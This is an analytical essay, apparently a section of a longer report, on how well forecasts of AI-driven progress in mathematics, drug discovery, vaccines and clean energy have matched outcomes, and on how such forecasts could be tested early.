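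**IBM's Watson, 2013.** Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In October 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". The center spent $62 million and stopped in 2016 without a system ready for patients. A separate product, Watson for Oncology, reached hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice from this product, which IBM had trained largely on invented patients.

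In one Indian study, Watson for Oncology agreed with doctors at the hospital studied on 93% of breast cancer cases, but this doesn't show that anyone lives longer. IBM began selling the product before it had a tested result, and in 2022 it sold most of its health data business.

Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent Alphabet founded in 2021 to design drugs with AI. In January 2025 he hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year" (Gulf News, *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year*, 2025). A year later he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Hassabis said he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials, which come before any test in people. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his original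 reference to drugs "in clinical trials".

On 17 November 2026, six weeks before its second deadline, Isomorphic Labs (2026) was still working to bring its first drugs "towards clinical trials". A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development, and investors don't seem to mind. The company has raised $7.1 billion since it missed the first deadline, according to figures in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). But the delay came before clinical trials, the slow part of the process, had started.

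### Forecasts about mathematics

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest about AI benchmarks. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it. Other researchers later collected forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the hardest such competition, and about research.

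| Date | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, 52% by June 2025 | 50.3% by June 2022, 94.8% by January 2025 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters (people with strong records on general questions) | 2.3% chance of an IMO gold medal by 2025 | Gold-medal score in July 2025 |
| 2022 | AI experts | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold-medal score in July 2025 |
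| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | Even odds by about 2050 of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Two solved in autumn 2026 |
| January 2024 | Manon Bischoff, science editor | "A few years" until AI could compete at the IMO | Gold-medal score 18 months later |
| July 2025 | Daniel Litt, mathematician | AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis "obviously not" clearly on the horizon | Proof 16 months later |

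The final MATH score comes from a forecasting question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* The two rows for 2022 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* quotes Bischoff. Willison (2025) quotes Litt, who added that the remaining obstacles might soon be overcome.

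Some AI researchers were more cautious than the contest's forecasters. Steinhardt had found the 52% forecast surprisingly high. Alexander Wei, who was Steinhardt's student at the time, predicted 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. That same month, Wei announced OpenAI's gold-medal score on the International Math Olympiad (IMO). The prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records a disagreement about the chance of IMO gold by 2025. Paul Christiano, who expected smooth progress, put it below 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AI could advance very suddenly, put it at 16% or more.

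Part of the explanation is that progress came in jumps. The 50.3% score came from a single Google model, whose results came out on the day the 2022 forecast fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have been too high if Google had published a day later. The IMO result also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and five were just enough for gold. A harder set could have delayed the medal by a year.

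In a 2023 survey, AI researchers expected a famous problem to take 27 years, which was about 24 years too long. Luck is a poor explanation for that error. The wording of the questions did affect the survey's dates. On when AI would beat people at every task, respondents who were given years and asked for the chance of success implied a date 34 years away, while those who were given chances and asked for years implied 17. But even half of the 27-year forecast would have been far too long.

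Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. By March 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected a public model to reach gold on the International Math Olympiad around December 2025 (*When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, 2024). Epoch AI found that median forecasts of AI benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close, though one was clearly too low.

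### AlphaFold, before and after

Biologists' doubts about predicting protein structures are harder to document, because few wrote down when they expected the problem to be solved. The best evidence comes from CASP, a structure-prediction contest held every two years. For about a decade before 2018, the best methods scored around 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its second version reached 87 in 2020. The Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said this advance came decades before many people in the field would have predicted. He was speaking after the event, in DeepMind's own announcement, but the flat scores before 2018 suggest that such pessimism had been reasonable.

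The biologist Andrei Lupas predicted that AlphaFold would "change medicine". Six years later, it has had a modest effect on which proteins biologists study, and the company founded to develop drugs with it has not yet announced dosing its first patient.

### How far the rule holds

Famous predictions are a biased sample, because people remember the spectacular misses. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a better test, because the same people answered many kinds of questions in advance. They underestimated AI progress on all four benchmarks with known results, but overestimated progress in climate hardware. For example, experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was about 10,000. This fits the rule, although the slow part here was building plants rather than treating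 patients.

Earlier forecasts of machine reasoning tended to be too optimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer didn't beat the world champion in a match until 1997. In 1976 a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but only by checking cases that people had prepared. People also overrated the reasoning of IBM's Watson. Even in 2021, a review of 64 AI forecasting questions found weak signs that forecasters were expecting progress too soon (cited in Open Philanthropy, 2023). So the tendency to underrate AI is fairly recent, and it could reverse again.

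Motives may explain some of the pattern. The medical promises came from people who were seeking money or defending a project, while most of the cautious forecasts about mathematics came from people with nothing to sell. But motives can't explain all of it. OpenAI also had something to sell in 2025, when it expected major scientific breakthroughs by 2028, and in mathematics they came two years earlier than that.

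### Vaccines and solar panels

COVID vaccines are the clearest case in which medicine moved faster than experts expected. In June 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked 28 vaccine specialists for a best-guess date and a soonest plausible date for three milestones (*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, 2020). *McGill-CMU Study* (Kish, 2020) gives the average answers.

| Milestone | Best guess | Soonest | What happened |
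|---|---|---|---|
| First results from a trial with at least 5,000 people | March 2021 | December 2020 | November 2020 |
| Vaccine for people at highest risk | March or April 2021 | February 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine for the general public | September or October 2021 | June 2021 | April 2021 in the United States |

All three came before the specialists' soonest date. The specialists also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit, but it showed about 95% protection. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* found less caution among more than 1,000 virus researchers surveyed in May 2020, most of whom thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months.

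The vaccines also quickly reached the last stage, wide use. According to *Pandemic preparedness and response*, the first approval came 326 days after scientists sequenced the virus, and vaccines saved over 14 million lives in their first year. But the 326 days don't include years of earlier work on mRNA and on other coronaviruses. Governments also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The case shows that medicine can move much faster when institutions want it to, but gives little evidence about what extra intelligence would add.

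Forecasters underestimated how quickly solar power would become cheaper. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, costs fell by about 80%, while the average projection implied a fall of 23%.

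Way and colleagues report that a forecast from 2010 based on Wright's law, a much simpler method, was far more accurate than the big energy models. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20 and output grows by about 44% a year, as solar output has, output doubles roughly every 1.9 years and costs fall by about 69% in ten years. Way and colleagues also cite tests of a version that includes error margins, in which about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies were as accurate as those margins implied.

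The law helps only with technologies that are already improving, and most are not. Way and colleagues note that fossil fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago, that carbon capture got no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and that nuclear power became more expensive. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) found that experts and models alike had underestimated progress in almost all of the energy technologies studied. But experts in 2022 overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and which actually cost $7.50. Someone who hopes that AI will invent a cheap way to capture carbon therefore has to explain why its cost would fall as the cost of solar panels did, when the cost of earlier carbon capture did not.

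### Starting from similar cases

A forecaster can use this record by choosing a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and checking how often they succeeded or how long they took. This gives a starting estimate, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is different this time.

The record of eradication campaigns is one way to judge the claim that a disease will become a relic of the past. Since 1909, health organisations have launched international campaigns to eradicate seven human diseases: hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, polio and Guinea worm. Only smallpox has been eradicated, and its final campaign, which began in 1967 with a ten-year target, finished ten months late. That gives a starting estimate of about one in seven for any one disease. Multiplying that estimate across the four diseases Amodei named in the investor video would be a mistake, because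 the same AI would work on all of them and the outcomes would probably be correlated. None of the four is an infection, unlike the seven above, so the estimate needs a large adjustment, and people will disagree about whether it should go up or down.

A forecast can depend more on the choice of past cases than on the arithmetic. Earlier vaccines suggested timelines for a COVID-19 vaccine that proved far too long. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* lists earlier vaccines that took 15 to 28 years and describes a target of 12 to 18 months as highly optimistic. Adding up the usual steps gave a date of 2036 in a New York Times estimate cited in *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches*. Even the Ebola vaccine, which developers had also rushed, would have suggested about five years.

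A forecast based on how often single projects succeed can also be too low when many teams are trying at once. The failure rates in *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* imply that a vaccine or drug entering trials has about an 11% chance of approval. If twenty enter and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90%. The COVID vaccines' chances were not fully independent, since most targeted the same protein, but the number of attempts still helped a great deal. AI could also help by supplying more good candidates, provided somebody pays to test them.

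The strongest objection to using reference classes here is that AI able to replace researchers has no precedent. Kane and colleagues gave a similar reason for asking experts about COVID vaccines instead of relying on history, and they were right. A forecaster in 1700 who relied on history would also have gone wrong, because thousands of years of it showed no sustained growth in income. If AI multiplies research effort millions of times, no past research programme is a close match.

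People said that the genome was unlike anything before it, but its use in medicine met familiar delays. AI could likewise be a new kind of researcher and still leave some later steps mostly unchanged. A forecaster can divide the path to a treated patient into stages and use history only for those steps. Most drugs that enter trials are never approved, and in BIO's figures for 2011 to 2020, those that were approved took an average of about 10.5 years from the start of phase 1. If Isomorphic's first drug enters trials at the very end of 2026 and takes that long, it will be approved in about mid-2037, roughly two years after the end of the ten-year period in which Hassabis thought disease might end.

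## How can such a forecast be tested before its date arrives?

Amodei's statement to investors is about 2036 and Hassabis's is about 2035, but anyone funding a hospital or a laboratory has to decide long before then how far to believe them. Past cases give a starting estimate. Forecasters can also break a prediction into steps with earlier dates or ask people with a record of accuracy for probabilities, and researchers can measure what AI does for science today, but all of these methods can mislead.

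### Breaking a forecast into steps

The forecast that most cancers will be curable by the end of 2036 can't be tested until "curable" is defined. If surviving for five years counts as being cured, the forecast has already come true in the United States, where the five-year survival rate for all cancers together is about 70%. A stricter version is that, by that date, regulators will have approved treatments that put more than half of patients with advanced cancer into complete remission for at least two years.

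The table splits this into four steps. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Step | Chance, judged on its own | Chance if the earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by the end of 2029 | 60% | 60% |
| By the end of 2031 it finds treatments that work in the laboratory against most advanced cancers | 30% | 30% |
| The treatments also work in patients | 30% | 70% |
| Trials and reviews finish by the end of 2036 | 30% | 87% |
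| All four | 1.6% | 11% |

Multiplying the first column gives 1.6%, which is right only if the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose there is a 25% chance that cancer has weak points that better research can find quickly, and a 75% chance that it doesn't. In the first case each of the last three steps has a 90% chance of success, and in the second case 10%. Each of these steps still has a 30% chance on average, but success at one suggests that cancer has such weak points, which makes success at the next more likely. This raises the overall chance of success nearly sevenfold.

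The odds of curing many cancers also depend on whether their cures are linked. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of advanced cancer and each has a 30% chance of becoming curable. If the chances are independent, at least six become curable about 5% of the time. If one discovery would cure all ten or none, the chance of at least six becoming curable is 30%.

The method is also easy to abuse. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. The product covers only one route to the outcome, and ordinary research might cure some cancers without powerful AI.

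The main advantage of dividing a forecast into steps is that the early steps can be checked before the forecast's final date. In this example, the arrival of powerful AI by the end of 2029 would raise the chance that the forecast comes true from 11% to 18%. If the treatments were also ready by the end of 2031, the chance would rise to 61%. If the treatments weren't ready by then, the forecast would be close to failing five years before its date.

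### What a panel of experts expected

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to collect forecasts about AI. Its 339 experts include much-cited AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, each person gives low, middle and high estimates and writes down their reasons.

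LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), from August and September of that year, covered science and medicine. These are the median experts' answers:

| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or gives substantial help | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI (3% in 2022) | – | about 30% | – |

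The mathematics forecast was far too cautious. AI settled the first Millennium problem about a year after the survey and the second two months later. A tenth of the experts had put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 10% or less. Many of the cautious experts argued that these problems need deep new concepts, which the current kind of AI couldn't produce. Later forecasts were not much better. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

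The panel's 10% for 2027 may still turn out too high when the question is scored, even though AI did the mathematics in 2026. Under the panel's rules, a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he noticed this rule, so he gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's figure for 2030. His 2% will probably score very well, but it would have badly misled anyone who read it as a forecast of what AI could do.

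Metaculus (2024) asked an even narrower question, and the median date from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The question requires an AI system that operates independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof might not count, because a mathematician guided the search.

The drug question counts only drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022, which seems to rule out both zasocitinib and rentosertib. Given how long trials usually take, even 5% of sales by 2030 looks high. For 2040, the median superforecaster expects 45%, the median expert 25% and the median member of the public 15%.

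Wording caused a bigger problem elsewhere. The panel had to predict what share of its own members would choose each of three scenarios in 2030 as the best description of AI progress, and the average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. Readers objected that this is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, since forecasters who were all certain that 23% of members would choose "rapid" would see no chance of it being the majority view. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report.

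### Six years of AI progress in two

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a much smaller survey about the speed of AI research. METR (2025) ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute and asked how likely AI was to progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight AI forecasting specialists gave a median of 20%, and ten superforecasters gave 8%.

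The question measures progress in effective compute. Doubling the computing power used for a model, while halving the amount its algorithms need for the same result, counts as a fourfold rise. The threshold is a threefold speed-up. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic, but used a different index, so its estimate isn't directly comparable with the threshold.

The survey also asked what evidence would change people's minds. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists' forecast would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. That observation would remove most of the disagreement between the two groups, and AI companies could make it well before 2029. If AI beat people at day-long tasks, neither group's forecast would change much, since many already expected that.

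The specialists and superforecasters remained far apart on what such a speed-up would do to the world. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the specialists' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold speed-up. Forecasts about cures and climate depend on questions about these wider effects, which better evidence about AI research would do little to answer. Only 18 people took part, so one or two different answers could have changed the medians a lot.

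### Can AI do the forecasting?

Asking a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, while an AI model answers at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares the two on a standard set of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. A live contest avoids this problem. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in one such contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin that could easily be chance.

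Breaking a forecast into steps requires answering conditional questions, such as how likely a drug is to work in patients if it worked in mice. According to Alexander, AI forecasters were significantly worse at such questions about a year earlier, and specialists think they still trail the best people.

Neither people nor machines have much of a record on questions like these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, points out that too few forecasts about advanced AI have come due. As a result, we can't tell whether events that forecasters call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

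A forecaster can build a record sooner by also making predictions for earlier years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked such predictions from their own scenario of very fast AI progress. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 75% of the predicted speed, something forecast to take ten years would take a little over thirteen.

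But whether a forecast appears to be on track depends on what we measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared a projection from benchmark scores with the work that agents do inside OpenAI. The projected length of the tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time was 33 times the actual length. Similarly, a medical forecast could look on schedule if we counted new molecules, but years behind if we counted patients. Amodei's 2024 essay offers almost no dated predictions between the arrival of powerful AI and the cures it predicts.

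### Could an AI have discovered general relativity?

Hassabis has proposed testing an AI system's scientific ability by training it only on what people knew in 1911, then seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen because most of what was needed to develop general relativity was already known. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and realised in 1907 that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone in a closed room. Mathematicians had been working on curved spaces since the 1850s. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. A system could therefore find the theory and check it against Mercury's orbit without a new experiment.

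Success would show that AI can produce a new way of seeing a problem, rather than only answer questions that people have already stated clearly. The 2026 results in mathematics don't settle whether it can, because people had posed most of those problems.

Running the test fairly would be hard. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. A later textbook misdated to before 1911 could give the answer away. Testers could also give it away because they already know it. For example, asking the system to describe gravity as curved space would supply the hardest idea.

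One success would also be only a single case, from a field where thinking was the main obstacle. A similar test in biology could use hundreds of cases. Researchers could train a model on everything published up to 2014, ask it which drugs then entering trials would work, and compare its choices with those of experts at the time. This would test the judgement that much of the medical forecast depends on, although good judgement wouldn't make any trial shorter.

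### Scientists with and without AI

Researchers can test what AI adds today by randomly assigning which scientists use it or which tasks it is used for. Without random assignment, any difference in results may only reflect that better-funded or more energetic people adopt new tools first.

In 2025, METR ran a trial to measure how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced software developers on 246 real tasks. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. But the gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask researchers how much AI speeds them up.

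A trial in a biology laboratory the same year, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, compared two groups of beginners, 153 people in total. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the full series of core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Trained biologists may also gain more or less from AI than beginners do.

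Such trials are getting harder to run. When METR tried to repeat its experiment with newer tools, some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI.

A trial can also show a gain that disappears once everyone has the tool. Suppose two teams share an instrument with 100 time slots a month. The team with AI prepares its samples faster and gets 60 slots, which leaves 40 for the other. The trial shows a 50% advantage, but the laboratory still makes 100 measurements. To avoid this, researchers would have to assign AI to whole laboratories and compare them.

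### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024, a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted a paper that seemed to describe a nearly ideal trial. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, team by team in random order. The tool supposedly led to 44% more materials discovered, 39% more patents filed, and 17% more product prototypes.

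This was the evidence that people on all sides lacked. It followed real scientists' ideas from discovery to product. It also reported a believable drawback, since most of the scientists said they enjoyed their work less. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and major newspapers reported its results. A leading economics journal was considering it for publication.

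In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked the two economists how the AI tool worked and how much it had really helped. They couldn't resolve the doubts, so they took them to MIT, which began a confidential review. That May, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing student privacy.

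For about six months, the most striking estimate of AI's effect on science rested on data that no outsider had seen, from a company that the paper didn't name. The economists who praised the paper could judge the statistics but not the materials science. A reader could have asked in the first week whether anyone independent had confirmed that the experiment took place. The same question applies to results that AI companies publish about themselves, including the internal data behind METR's estimate for Anthropic, although METR's staff did examine that data.

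The withdrawal isn't evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists. It leaves the question where it was before the paper appeared.

### Measuring the bottlenecks field by field

Benjamin Jones wants to measure the three quantities in his model rather than rely on general arguments about AI and research. Researchers would first list the tasks in a field and compare how much people and AI get done per dollar on each. If AI solves 90 problems an hour for $3 and a person solves 3 an hour for $60, AI has a 600-fold advantage at that task. Repeating this for every task would also give the automation share.

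Jones's example is PaperBench, a test in which AI tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. It splits the work into 8,316 separately graded parts, and the best model in early 2025 scored 21%. If all the parts cost the same and AI became infinitely productive at that 21%, Jones's rule with θ at −1 would give a maximum speed-up of about 1.6 times. Today's models would do much better, but reproducing a paper doesn't involve choosing what to study.

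The third quantity, θ, is the hardest to measure. Jones suggests experiments that vary how much effort goes into each task. Suppose thinking and laboratory work have equal weight, and some teams get twice as much thinking. Their output rises by 33% if θ is −1 and by 41% if θ is 0, a difference that variation in team quality would easily hide. With ten times as much thinking, output rises to 1.8 times its original level if θ is −1 and 3.2 times if θ is 0, a much easier difference to detect. Cheap AI makes that larger experiment affordable for the first time. In cancer research, though, each team's result could take years.

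### Who gains from the forecast?

Hopeful forecasts help company leaders attract investors and staff, but these leaders also see new models before anyone else. Outsiders have to weigh that incentive against the leaders' better information. In January 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Mayland called this statement the biggest factor in his own forecast. About 20 months later, an AI model did solve one, but it was OpenAI's rather than DeepMind's.

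Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. This is a good reason to take company leaders' forecasts about AI models seriously, but it is little evidence for their forecasts involving patients, and Hassabis has already missed one date for clinical trials.

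Critics have motives too. Doctors who raise false hopes may have to face the patients, but they suffer almost no consequences for failing to foresee a cure. Established drug companies benefit if investors believe that only firms with long experience of trials can succeed, though they would also profit from cheaper discovery. Critics also rarely say how unlikely they think a cure is or what result would change their minds, so their forecasts are as hard to grade as the optimists'.

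Stanford HAI (2026) notes that scientists are unlikely to test an AI system's hypothesis without good reason to expect a result, because testing is slow and expensive. If laboratories with no stake in AI began to spend much of their own budgets on such tests, that would be better evidence than more statements in interviews, because the laboratories would be risking their own money.

### Early signs to watch

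At the average pace of the last decade, a drug approved at the end of 2036 will have entered phase 1 trials in mid-2026. Unless trials become much faster, most of the drugs that will determine whether the ten-year forecasts for medicine come true are already in trials.

| What to watch | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Medicine:** phase 2 trials of drugs whose targets AI chose | At least half of the first 30 succeed, which would happen by luck only about 4% of the time at the usual rate of one in three | About a third succeed, as with other drugs |
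| Rentosertib's phase 3 results, expected in late 2029 | A clear benefit over placebo | No benefit, or serious liver problems |
| Number of new drugs entering trials | Several times today's number, with faster recruitment of patients | Many more candidates, but no more trials |
| Early measurements of benefit | Regulators accept one for Alzheimer's or ageing that responds within months | Developers still have to wait years for each answer |
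| **Climate:** existing fossil-fuel power stations | Owners close them early because new clean power costs less than their fuel | Clean power mostly meets new demand |
| Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air | Costs fall steadily towards $100 a tonne as output grows | Costs barely fall as companies build more of them |
| Battery materials that AI proposed | One passes ageing tests and a manufacturer orders it in bulk | Laboratories announce more predicted crystals but no products |
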